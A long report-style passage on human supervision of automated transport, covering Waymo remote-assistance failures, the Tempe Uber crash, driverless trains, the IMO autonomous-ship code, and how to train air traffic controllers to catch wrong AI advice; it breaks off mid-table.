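In September 2025 news media reported that a Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update.

According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car with nobody aboard came upon a school bus picking up students in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus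 while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not yet give a cause. It does show that the software stopped the car correctly and that the car moved on after a human agent gave a wrong answer. Markey's office suggested that the agent might have seen an outdated picture. A slightly old picture would not explain the mistake, because the arms were out when the car stopped and still out when it left.

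Every company told the senator that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This is believable when the sensors can measure the danger, as in Waymo's example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. In Austin, however, the agent was answering a question about the same fact the vehicle needed to recognise that the advice was wrong. A vehicle requests help when its own assessment is uncertain, which is also when it is least able to reject a bad answer.

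The design of the question could compensate for this. A wrong "no" sent the car past children boarding a bus, whereas a wrong "yes" would have kept it waiting for perhaps a minute. The software could require two agents to agree on "no" but accept a single "yes", or it could show the agent a close view of the stop arms before accepting an answer. Both measures take staff time, so they belong in the staffing calculation.

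Waymo says it certifies agents for each type of request, and that after a mistake it immediately removes the certification and retrains the agent. It also measures whether agents answer correctly and how long they take. Retraining helps an agent with the next answer, but it does not remove the one-word release. Measuring speed could also encourage quick answers to questions that need a second look, so companies should not set speed targets for safety questions.

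### Vehicles that do not ask

Remote assistance also depends on the vehicle detecting that it needs help. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into active construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

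Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). After the November ban, Waymo suspended its commercial freeway rides in every market. It said the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The ban will remain in place until Waymo satisfies the DMV that its corrections work.

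The DMV's published reasons concern the cars' driving, not the remote staff. If the software mistook the closed lanes for open road, it had no reason to request help, and Waymo's agents do not continuously watch the cars. Again, three cars in the same closure suggest a shared cause. A supervisor could have kept later cars away after the first one entered, but only if something other than a request from the car had alerted them. Useful triggers would include notices of planned roadworks, a call from the highway patrol, or a vehicle entering an area where other traffic has disappeared.

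These failures occur in a service that appears safer than ordinary driving. Over its first 127 million driverless miles, Waymo counted 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. Remote staff matter mainly in unusual situations.

#### Tempe, 2018

Having somebody watch every vehicle does not always prevent fatal crashes. Uber did this in its test cars, with the person in the driving seat and the controls within reach. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

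The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because the company was worried about false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television programme on a phone for much of the trip, looked up about a second before the collision and braked after it.

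The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had recently cut the crew from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the footage.

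Uber's operator was watching a television programme, which is misconduct, so we can learn little from the case about how well a conscientious observer would have done. It does show the danger of a company relying on vigilance without checking it. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching applies to conscientious people too, and a remote monitor has a harder job than Uber's operator did, because they have a narrower view, see events after a delay and may have to watch several vehicles at once.

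A company that needs continuous monitoring should rotate staff at least every half hour, give them something active to do and measure whether they notice events planted as tests. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks. That may be workable for people who answer requests, if fatigue is well controlled, but it would suit continuous monitoring poorly. Tesla limits active work to about 7.5 hours a shift and uses software to detect inattention.

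### Driverless trains

Urban railways have the longest experience with supervision from a distance. The industry grades train automation from 0 to 4. At grade 2 a driver remains in the cab while the train largely drives itself, at grade 3 an attendant rides along, and at grade 4 the train needs no staff aboard. Lille in France has run a driverless metro since 1983, and Copenhagen since 2002.

Metros have features that make the remote operator's job easier and that road vehicles cannot copy. The track is separate from streets, signalling automatically keeps trains apart, and platform doors or detectors guard against people on the line. If something seems wrong, a train can stop, and it is usually safe where it stands. Control room staff mostly deal with jammed doors, passenger alarms and broken equipment, so they assist trains more than they drive them. The international standard IEC 62267,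 from 2009, sets safety requirements for driverless and unattended trains on their own guideway.

Stopping is dangerous if there is smoke in a tunnel, or if passengers lose patience and climb down to the track. A power cut can also stop every train at once. The speed of the response is then limited by the number of people who can reach the trains on foot, and the same staffing formula applies. For example, if 12 trains stop between stations and four teams each need 30 minutes to empty one, passengers on the last trains wait an hour for a team to arrive. A railway that plans to remove its onboard staff should do this calculation before it counts the saving.

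Freight trains in remote places need less passenger protection but face other hazards. Since 2019 the mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless iron-ore trains in Western Australia, supervised from Perth, roughly 1,500 kilometres away. A loaded ore train can need more than a kilometre to stop, so if a lorry is stuck on a level crossing, braking may be too late by the time an operator sees it on the locomotive's camera. Detectors at the crossing therefore have to give an earlier warning. Ordinary main lines also have trespassers, animals and mixed traffic, and passenger trains there still have drivers almost everywhere.

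### Ships

Ships have the most detailed new rules. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for cargo ships that use autonomous or remotely operated functions. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), the code applies to ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. It took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to come into force in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

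IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) requires a human master to be responsible for each ship at all times. The master may work ashore in a remote operations centre, but must be aboard if anyone else is aboard. Several masters may share a voyage, though only one can be responsible at any moment. Remote operators need training in remote operation and qualifications at least equal to those required by the international convention on seafarers' training. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA, 2025) already has a pilot framework for certifying remote operators.

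The code covers most of the conditions of meaningful control. Operators must be able to interpret the system's outputs, check its decisions and override it. They must have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take over. The override must work immediately and independently of the system it overrides. Only one place can have control at a time, and both the ship and the centre must show which one has it. This prevents conflicting orders like those at Überlingen.

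A remote operator usually has more time to react when supervising a ship than when supervising a car. Two ships approaching head-on at 12 knots each, 6 nautical miles apart, will collide in 15 minutes. That gives an operator ashore time to study the situation, provided that a person or system has drawn attention to it. The slower pace also makes for long, quiet watches, and the code calls for duties designed "to maintain operational attentiveness" without explaining how.

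If the connection fails, the ship must enter a fallback state, a safe condition that its designers have defined and tested beforehand. Reaching a safe condition is harder at sea than on a railway, because a ship that stops its engines in a busy channel drifts. The code therefore requires a risk assessment of each fallback state. It also requires the connection to keep its capacity after any single failure.

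The code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. Each ship needs its own minimum staffing document, and a centre with several ships needs an approved plan that covers all of them. In the code's example, a centre approved for one ship may need its approval reviewed when it adds a second. Screens that show alerts from several ships must sort them by ship and let an operator pass a ship's alerts to a colleague. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship counts as an alarm.

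Under another clause, anyone responsible for managing a ship's operations should "always be able and prepared to take over" its autonomous functions without putting the task at risk. Taken literally, this means that a centre needs enough qualified people to take over every ship that a single event could affect. An operator supervising three ships could take over one that had a problem, but could not properly take over all three if a satellite failure sent them into fallback together. Authorities could apply this reading now, without waiting for the mandatory code.

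### Rules for remote staff on the road

The United States has no comparable federal standard for remote assistance. Companies refer instead to a 2023 best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. The document limits assistance to information and advice. Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against it in 2025. Such an audit can confirm that a company follows its procedures, but not how long vehicles wait for assistance when delays are at their worst.

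States have moved further. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules on 28 April 2026 that include standards for remote operations staff and wider data reporting, as Sierra Daily News describes. Regulators would learn most from a few figures that companies now keep private: requests per thousand miles, the average and longest waits, the share of wrong answers, and the most simultaneous requests the team has handled in a drill.

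The California rules also let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless vehicles must leave and may not enter. A fire chief can then direct the whole fleet without phoning about each car. This works only if the cars inside the zone can get out by themselves. In a power cut like San Francisco's, an order to leave could produce another wave of requests to the same remote staff, so companies should test a mass withdrawal when that team is already fully loaded.

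## Training the staff who will use the system

Control room staffing figures, controllers' time budgets and screens that show pilots the evidence behind a diversion all depend on staff being able to answer correctly at the planned speed. Training has to build these skills and keep them from fading once the software takes over most of the work.

Trainers first compare the job before and after the AI arrives. They list the new skills staff will need and the existing skills they may lose, and write standards that an instructor can check by observation. They then train and assess staff, and revise the course based on the results. *Training Challenges in Human – Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation* (Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry, 2026) recommends this cycle, usually called ADDIE (analysis, design, development, implementation, evaluation). Its analysis is qualitative and includes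 no trial, so it helps to organise a course but cannot show which exercises work.

### Comparing the job before and after

EASA expects an applicant to identify the new competencies that users will need, assess the risk of de-skilling (the loss of abilities that people no longer use), and respond with a training needs analysis. This analysis compares what the job will demand with what staff can already do, and the gap determines the content of the course.

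Take a controller of high-altitude traffic whose new software finds conflicts, recommends a solution and waits for consent. The entries below are illustrations.

| Task | Before | After | Skill to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding conflicts | Scans the traffic | Software flags most conflicts | Endangered: scanning without a prompt |
| Solving them | Thinks of a solution | Judges a solution | Endangered: inventing solutions. New: judging one quickly |
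| Knowing the traffic | Comes from doing the work | Needs deliberate effort | Endangered: predicting where aircraft will be |
| Handing over to the next shift | Describes the traffic | Also describes rejected advice and suspected faults | New: reporting on the software |
| Software failure | Does not arise | Takes over all conflicts at once | New: recovering the full task under load |

Controllers should do much of this comparison themselves. Bruder's *User Participation in the Design of Trustworthy Human-AI-Collaboration in Air-Traffic Control* describes workshops in which users assessed which of their tasks they could delegate to an AI and how the delegation should work. Controllers know what else they gain by doing a task, which the software's designers may not. For example, working out a solution also teaches a controller where the surrounding aircraft are going, which they may not learn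 if they accept the software's solution.

The next step is to describe each skill as behaviour that an instructor can see. "Understands the limits of the software" is a poor standard because two instructors will judge it differently. "Before accepting a turn, names the nearest aircraft on the new heading" is better, as is "notices within 30 seconds that the software has stopped receiving altitude data". The time limit in the second example should be based on how long staff have to make the decision.

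### Competency-based and evidence-based training

Aviation already has a framework for such standards. In competency-based training, trainees finish when they show the required behaviour, not when they complete a set number of hours. Instructors grade broad competencies, such as communication, workload management and problem solving, by looking for specific actions.

Evidence-based training applies this approach to airline pilots' regular simulator sessions. Older sessions repeated a fixed list of manoeuvres, many chosen because of accidents to early jets. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, published a manual for the newer method in 2013. Under this method, accident reports, flight data and observations of normal flights are used to decide what crews should practise. Each session begins with a realistic flight in which the instructor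 identifies the crew's weaknesses, and the crew works on them in later exercises.

Ziakkas and colleagues want to add AI skills to both methods. One of their better ideas is to have instructors assess how a crew handles confusion. A crew that handles it well says aloud that the advice is not what it expected, reduces other work and tries to find out why. Ziakkas and colleagues propose scenarios in which the AI behaves ambiguously and no answer is clearly right, followed by a discussion of how the crew coped. These exercises suit training better than pass-or-fail tests, because examiners cannot fairly fail somebody on a question like that.

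Evidence-based training is weaker when an AI system is new, because there are no records yet of its failures in service. The first course has to rely on the manufacturer's tests, trials with operators and informed guesses. Operating organisations should date each exercise and record why they included it, so that instructors can replace guesses with real cases during the first year.

### Teaching how the system works and where it fails

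Operators need to understand the software well enough to predict problems, but they don't need to know how to build a neural network. They need to know what data the software uses, what it ignores, what its confidence figures mean and where its operational domain ends. The Hamburg diversion study showed that a lecture on these limits may not be enough.

In a more demanding exercise, trainees study a situation and predict whether the system's advice will be good before seeing it. They might be given a sector with a thunderstorm that is missing from the software's data and have to say which recommendations will be poor as a result. The instructor can then compare their predictions with the actual output. A trainee who predicts badly has learned the list of the system's limits but does not know how to apply it.

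New staff also need to learn to do the task without the AI before they use it. Ophthalmology Times' *Using medical AI as ‘autopilot’ risks deskilling of clinicians* (2026) reports advice that Lufthansa's flight safety department and eye researchers in London drew up for doctors. They warn of "never-skilling", in which a beginner who always has the AI never develops independent judgement. In a control room, this risk grows as staff who once did the work unaided retire.

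### Practice with wrong advice

Telling people that a system can fail has much less effect than letting them experience a failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students and later excluded one. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when a part failed, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs.

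Every student heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. Half of them practised with an aid that missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had detected. The other half practised with an aid that worked perfectly. All of them then worked for 100 minutes, and the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one.

| Measure | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed faults |
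|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The results for the second missed fault show that the students without failure practice caught up after one real failure. An operating organisation can therefore choose whether its staff learn this lesson in a simulator or in live operation, where a missed fault could do more harm.

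But practice with faults that the aid missed did not help students deal with wrong advice. At the end of the test the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had looked at only about 60% of the information they needed to verify earlier diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, in which students who had met false diagnoses in practice checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look harder for faults that the aid had missed.

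Practice therefore has to cover each function separately. Controllers who have learned to find conflicts that the software missed still need exercises in which it finds a conflict but suggests a bad solution. Jürgen Sauer, Alain Chavaillaz and David Wastell reported a similar result in 2016 from tests of 45 people a week after training. Participants who had trained with missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. The differences in trust created by the training disappeared during the test session, so one course may not have a lasting effect.

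Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger experiment on false diagnoses with 88 students. Half of them received a false diagnosis at the start of the session, and all of them received one at the end, after 5 or 20 correct ones. Of the 44 students who had received an early false diagnosis, 2 followed the final one, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The students who had received the early false diagnosis also viewed slightly more of the relevant information throughout the session (97% against 92%), without taking longer.

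The experiments were small, and the participants were students who worked with the aid for a few hours, so none of them had to stay alert for months. The results also don't show that training removes the problem. Of the 11 students who followed the final false diagnosis, five had looked at all the information that contradicted it, but four of those five seem not to have properly taken it in. An instructor who only checks that trainees look at the right display will miss this failure.

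Dietrich Manzey, who worked on both experiments, reviewed the research with Raja Parasuraman in 2010. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, they concluded that experts as well as beginners become complacent, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments are consistent with this if "prevent" means eliminate, because experiencing a failure reduced errors but did not eliminate them. EASA's guidance asks applicants to ensure that a system carries "no risk of creating over-reliance", which is more than the evidence supports. A safety case should instead assume that trained staff will miss some wrong advice, and estimate how much.

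The review also found that complacency arises when other manual tasks compete for attention. Exercises should therefore present wrong advice while the trainee is talking to a crew or handling another problem. An exercise with one conflict, one recommendation and nothing else to do tests only whether the trainee can recognise an error when looking for one.

### Errors that are rare at work and frequent in training

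If a good system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, for example, a controller who sees 200 a week would meet an error about every five weeks. No course can reproduce this rate, because trainees would spend weeks waiting for an error. If 12 of 100 recommendations in a course are wrong, errors are 120 times as common as at work.

Trainees who see the software make errors in a simulator may come to distrust it and reject good advice, which wastes its benefits and adds to their workload. Or they may assume that errors happen only in the simulator and stop looking for them at work.

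Instructors can deal with the first by teaching trainees how to respond to a warning sign. Suppose a message about missing data accompanies half of all wrong recommendations and 1% of correct ones. By Bayes' rule, which combines the strength of a sign with how common errors are,

chance that advice is wrong, given the message = (error rate × 0.5) ÷ (error rate × 0.5 + (1 − error rate) × 0.01)

When the message appears, the advice has an 87% chance of being wrong at the training error rate of 12%, but only a 5% chance at the real rate of 0.1%. A controller who learned in the simulator to reject advice whenever the message appears would therefore be wrong 19 times in 20 at work. The right habit is to check the advice carefully. The message would accompany only about two of the 200 weekly recommendations, so these checks would take little time.

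The message would still miss half of the errors, and to catch the rest the controller needs a quick routine check of every recommendation. Instructors should tell trainees that errors are far more frequent in the course than in service and give the best estimate of the real rate. They should also include at least one long session in which all the advice is right, without telling trainees which session it is. Trainees should lose marks for rejecting good advice without a reason as well as for accepting bad advice.

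Staff who learn from training that errors only happen in simulators need that belief corrected at work. Airport security does this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener that the threat was artificial. Real threats are rare, but the simulated ones appear often enough that screeners expect them. The software also measures how well screeners perform.

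The method does not transfer directly to air traffic control, because a false instruction could reach a real aircraft before anyone cancelled it. It is safer where there is a delay between approving a decision and carrying it out. A freight planner's software could include a few impossible assignments each week and block them automatically if the planner approved them. An air traffic control unit could instead replay recorded traffic with altered advice for controllers, for 15 minutes at the end of a quiet shift. Staff should know about these tests, and managers should use the results for training, not discipline.

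### Rejecting advice and giving reasons

An operator who notices an error still has to act on it, perhaps with a supervisor watching and other work waiting. Exercises should therefore have the trainee reject the advice, choose something else, carry it out and record why. The reason can be brief, such as "military area active", but it should name a fact that someone else could check. "Did not feel right" may be honest and can still lead to a useful discussion, but the manufacturer can learn little from it.

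Trainees should practise under realistic pressure. The instructor might play a manager who asks why the controller is delaying a flight when the software has found a shorter route. According to EASA, systems at AI Level 2B can also present arguments for the outcome they recommend. Trainees need to learn when to consider an argument and when to end the discussion, because time spent answering the software leaves less time for the decision. A simple rule is to set a point after which operators act on their own plan without further discussion.

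Operators also need to be able to reject the system's advice without harming their careers. Aviation's principle of "just culture" protects staff who report honest mistakes but still holds them responsible for gross negligence. Ziakkas and colleagues argue that this principle becomes more fragile when people see an algorithm's recommendation as authoritative. If managers question only the controllers who rejected advice, others may become reluctant to reject it. Reviews should therefore also examine a sample of accepted recommendations, including some with good outcomes.

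### Working without the AI

Studies of airline pilots have measured the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

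Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach to landing. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The two studies' findings differ somewhat on how well pilots keep their handling skills, but the larger study measured precision on a demanding approach, where small losses are easier to see.

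Thinking skills matter more for controllers and dispatchers because their work involves little manual control. The nearest evidence on AI comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. But it suggests that unaided performance can drop within months, even among experienced staff.

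In an EASA survey of aviation professionals, acceptance of AI averaged 4.4 out of 7 and participants worried about de-skilling, according to Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation*. Their concern should make practice without the AI easier to introduce, though it does not show that skills have been lost.

Airlines already have a model for maintaining manual skills. A non-mandatory EASA safety bulletin recommends that an airline's manual describe the conditions and procedures for manual flying. It also recommends that the airline use flight data to monitor how the precision of manual flying changes, so it can adjust its policy to balance the benefits of practice against the drawbacks. A control centre could take a similar approach by specifying the traffic levels at which a controller may hide the system's recommendations, keeping the last-second collision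 warning on, and recording how well the controller finds conflicts unaided.

Planned practice does not show whether staff can cope when the software fails without notice. Ophthalmology Times reports advice to include unannounced "surprise breaks" from the AI. In transport, these should be tried in a simulator first, because removing support from a busy controller creates the danger the exercise is meant to prepare for. Trainees should also practise turning off only part of the automation. Aviation's "golden rule" is that operators who no longer understand what an automated system is doing should reduce the automation step by step until they do. A controller could, for example, switch off the recommendations and keep the conflict warnings.

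### Human-AI resource management

Crew resource management training teaches flight crews to use all their resources, including equipment, procedures and one another. Airlines developed it after accidents in which competent crews failed to share what they knew. In December 1978 a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. Other crew members mentioned the falling fuel level, but too mildly to change his plan. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

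EASA proposes an equivalent for work with AI, called human-AI resource management. It introduces this as a design objective under which the applicant should minimise errors in cooperation between the user and the system. Instructors can also use EASA's list of these errors to create exercises.

Users may lose track of which tasks the system is handling. To train them to keep track, an instructor can stop the simulation, ask who is responsible for each aircraft, and compare the answer with the system's record. Users may also expect the traffic to move differently from how the system predicts. If a controller expects a flight to climb and the software predicts it will stay level, the actions each takes can be reasonable on that assumption and still produce a conflict.

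Cross-checking becomes harder when an AI replaces one of two people. EASA wants the revised procedures to be at least as effective as those of the human pair. Instructors can test this by planting an error in the human's work, such as a wrong altitude, and seeing whether the person or the AI catches it. If two people caught nine of ten planted errors and a person working with the AI catches six, the procedure needs changing before the training course does.

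Crew training can teach a captain to listen and a first officer to speak up, but in a human-AI team only the human can be trained this way. If the software gives its most important warning in the same tone as a routine message, as the Royal Majesty's GPS unit did, training the operator to listen harder is a poor substitute for redesigning the warning.

### Instructors, supervisors and remote staff

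EASA expects awareness training at every level, including top management, and for instructors, examiners, regulators and inspectors. These groups need different training. Instructors have to create a convincing error without giving it away by their behaviour, and they should ask trainees how they reached good decisions as well as bad ones. Before they grade anyone, instructors should mark the same recorded session separately and discuss where their marks differ. Otherwise a trainee's result may depend on which instructor marked it.

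Supervisors decide when staff stop using the system, who covers the extra work and what happens to people who reject its advice. They should practise switching it off as a team exercise. A supervisor who has never reduced traffic because the software failed will probably wait too long to do so, since it causes visible delays to avoid a danger that is still hypothetical.

Remote staff need practice with the delayed, narrow and silent picture they will have at work. EASA's June 2026 draft guidance on advanced automation covers operations in which the user is present only remotely, so this training will matter more in aviation too. The wrong answer given to the Waymo car in Austin suggests an exercise in which agents answer recorded safety questions whose true answers the company already knows. Companies could place some of these in the normal queue during quiet periods. The recordings should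 include stopped school buses with the signals on and off, so that agents don't learn to give the same answer every time.

Remote teams also need drills for simultaneous requests, because practising one request at a time does not teach a team whom to serve first when 300 vehicles stop in a power cut. The staff who answer calls from the emergency services should take part, and the drill should run long enough for the queue to grow.

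### An example syllabus for a controller

This example syllabus is for an experienced controller who will use the conflict adviser described above. A new controller would first qualify without the adviser.

| Module | Hours | Exercises | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the adviser works and fails | 3 | Predict good and bad advice in 20 recorded situations | 17 correct predictions |
| Normal use | 4 | 60 recommendations, all correct; trainees do not know this | Accepts or rejects within the time budget |
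| Wrong advice | 6 | 100 conflicts, with 6 wrong solutions and 6 missing warnings | Explains every error in the discussion afterwards |
| Rejecting and giving reasons | 2 | 10 rejections, some under pressure from a supervisor | Acts in time and names a checkable reason |
| Working without the adviser | 4 | Two planned failures and two unannounced ones | Keeps all aircraft separated and asks for help early |
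| Teamwork | 2 | Shift handovers and a planted human error | Reports faults and rejected advice to the next controller |
| Assessment | 3 | 60 conflicts, with 4 wrong solutions and 4 missing warnings | See below |

The course takes 24 hours, spread over at least two weeks so that trainees return to the exercises after a break. Two errors changed students' behaviour in the experiments by Bahner and colleagues, but the wrong-advice module includes 12 because controllers face more varied traffic and could easily memorise one example of each kind of error.

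A pass standard based only on detected errors is unreliable. If the pass mark is seven of the eight errors, a controller who catches 95% of errors in the long run would pass 94% of the time, but one who catches only 80% would still pass half the time. Requiring all eight would fail a third of the better controllers. With 20 errors and a pass mark of 18, the pass rates would be 92% and 21%, but the assessment would either take much longer or contain errors so often that controllers would expect them.

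The assessment should therefore also measure checking, which the examiner can observe on every recommendation. The standard could be that the controller looks at the surrounding traffic before accepting at least 50 of the 56 recommendations. Somebody who checks three times in four would almost never meet this standard. An eye tracker can record the checks, or the controller can name the aircraft that matter. Naming them is better evidence, because some students in the experiments looked at the right information without taking it in. The controller should also reject no more than three of the 52 correct recommendations without a good reason.

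After the course, each controller would work five shifts with a coach, then spend an hour a week working without the recommendations in moderate traffic. A four-hour refresher would follow every six months, half of it without the adviser and half with wrong advice. Airlines commonly use a six-month interval for simulator training, but the experiments on failure practice covered only hours or days, so they do not show whether six months is suitable here. A control centre can find its own interval by retesting half the group after three months and half after six, and comparing each half's results with its results at the end of the course.

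Some refresher training should be tied to system updates. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on EASA's proposed AI rules, reports that the agency does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning while in service. Manufacturers have to train the model offline and introduce each update through a documented process. Each update therefore has a date and a list of changes, so the operating organisation can decide beforehand whether staff need a briefing or new exercises. Updates that fix a known fault need attention too, because controllers may keep compensating for the fault.

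For a centre with 60 controllers, the course takes 1,440 hours, about a year's work for one person, and the refreshers take another 480 hours a year. Simulator sessions also need instructors and people to play the pilots. These hours are hard to spare in a profession that is already short of staff, and a manager may be tempted to cut the practice without the AI because nobody will notice the loss in normal traffic. Any estimate of the staff time the adviser saves should subtract the training hours.

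### Introducing functions gradually

LOKI, the four-year DLR project that developed the digital controller DIRC, examined what makes cooperation between aviation staff and AI trustworthy. DLR also intended it to produce requirements for selecting and training staff. In its 2026 summary of the results, DLR concludes that trust depends on clear information about what the AI can and cannot do, suitable training and the gradual introduction of new functions, as well as on performance.

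DLR gives no figures for this finding and does not describe a comparison between introducing the functions gradually and introducing them all at once. The finding should count as informed advice from a project that worked closely with pilots and controllers. The experiments on failure practice indirectly support part of this advice. If people learn to distrust each function separately, it makes sense to introduce conflict warnings first and recommendations later, with exercises on wrong advice for each.

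Gradual introduction can also make staff less cautious. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust rose while the aid kept giving correct diagnoses and dropped sharply after a failure. Staff who start with a simple, reliable function could therefore place too much trust in a harder one introduced three months later. Controllers should pass the exercises for each new function before it appears on their screens, however well the previous one has performed.

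### The duty of AI literacy in the European Union

The EU's AI Act also has a training duty, but lawmakers weakened it in 2026. The original Article 4 obliged organisations that supply or use AI to ensure their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since late July, requires them only to "take measures to support the development" of that literacy. They must take account of people's knowledge and experience and the context of use, but need not guarantee any level for any individual. Lawmakers said they made the change because the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small companies in particular.

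Older advice can therefore mislead. In Halldale's article, the head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez still describes Article 4 as requiring a sufficient level of literacy. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says organisations need no standard course, external certificate or AI officer. The regulator recommends that they record who took part in training and what it covered, because a lack of literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if somebody is harmed. It suggests starting with a basic understanding of AI, then covering the organisation's own systems, and ending with training for each role.

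The Article 4 duty does not cover every AI system in transport. The amended Act applies only a few of its articles to high-risk AI in products covered by certain sectoral safety laws, and Article 4 is not one of them. The sectors include rail, marine equipment and motor vehicles. Aviation has a similar arrangement, in which EU lawmakers write the AI requirements into aviation rules. Article 4 may therefore require an operating organisation to help its office staff understand a chatbot, while the organisation's duty to train people on a safety-critical AI adviser comes from sector rules that are still developing. EASA plans a second proposal to link its AI framework to existing aviation regulations.

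A general AI course would not prepare a controller for either kind of failure in the experiments, whatever Article 4 covers. EASA's guidance is more suitable because it recommends that licences and certificates take account of AI and that training include the particular system and its working environment. Until that guidance becomes binding, a railway or control centre can require in its own rules that staff pass an assessment on the AI adviser before working with it.

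## Writing the scenarios

An assessment tests staff only on the situations its writers thought to include. Each situation is a scenario, with a defined starting state and a series of events that the operator and the system have to handle together. An operating organisation needs scenarios for courses, trials of new systems and checks after updates, so it makes sense to build one collection for all three.

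Testers write scenarios because waiting for the situations to occur takes too long. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as American drivers. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, call testing by distance infeasible once a car does all the driving itself, even if only in some conditions. Waiting for a good conflict adviser to fail is also slow, because its errors may be weeks apart.

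### Turning the operational domain into conditions

Scenario writers start from the operational domain and break it into conditions with definite values, such as visibility, the number of aircraft in the sector and which radars are working. They then add conditions that describe the people, which engineers tend to leave out: how many staff are on duty, whether a shift is changing, what else the operator is doing and how long they have used the AI.

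Each limit needs a number. "Moderate traffic" is too vague to test, but with a limit of "up to 18 aircraft" the writers can set scenarios at 12, 18 and 20 aircraft. The scenario with 20 aircraft tests whether the software warns that it has left its domain and whether the controller can take over the work. Finding the true limit is hard, and Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn of the engineering firm Synoptix call the validation of such domains an open research question in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025).

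### What if this step is wrong, late or missing?

Analysts next write a timeline of who does what in each task. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, did this for a HAIKU tower assistant that suggests the order in which aircraft use a single runway. In their example, one aircraft is due to land, a second to take off and a third to land. The third speeds up, which leaves too short a gap for the take-off, so the software moves the third aircraft's landing ahead of the take-off.

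Scenario writers can find candidates by asking what happens if each step is missing, wrong or late. Most of the entries below are illustrations, but Kirwan and colleagues examined the failed connection.

| Step | Missing | Wrong | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
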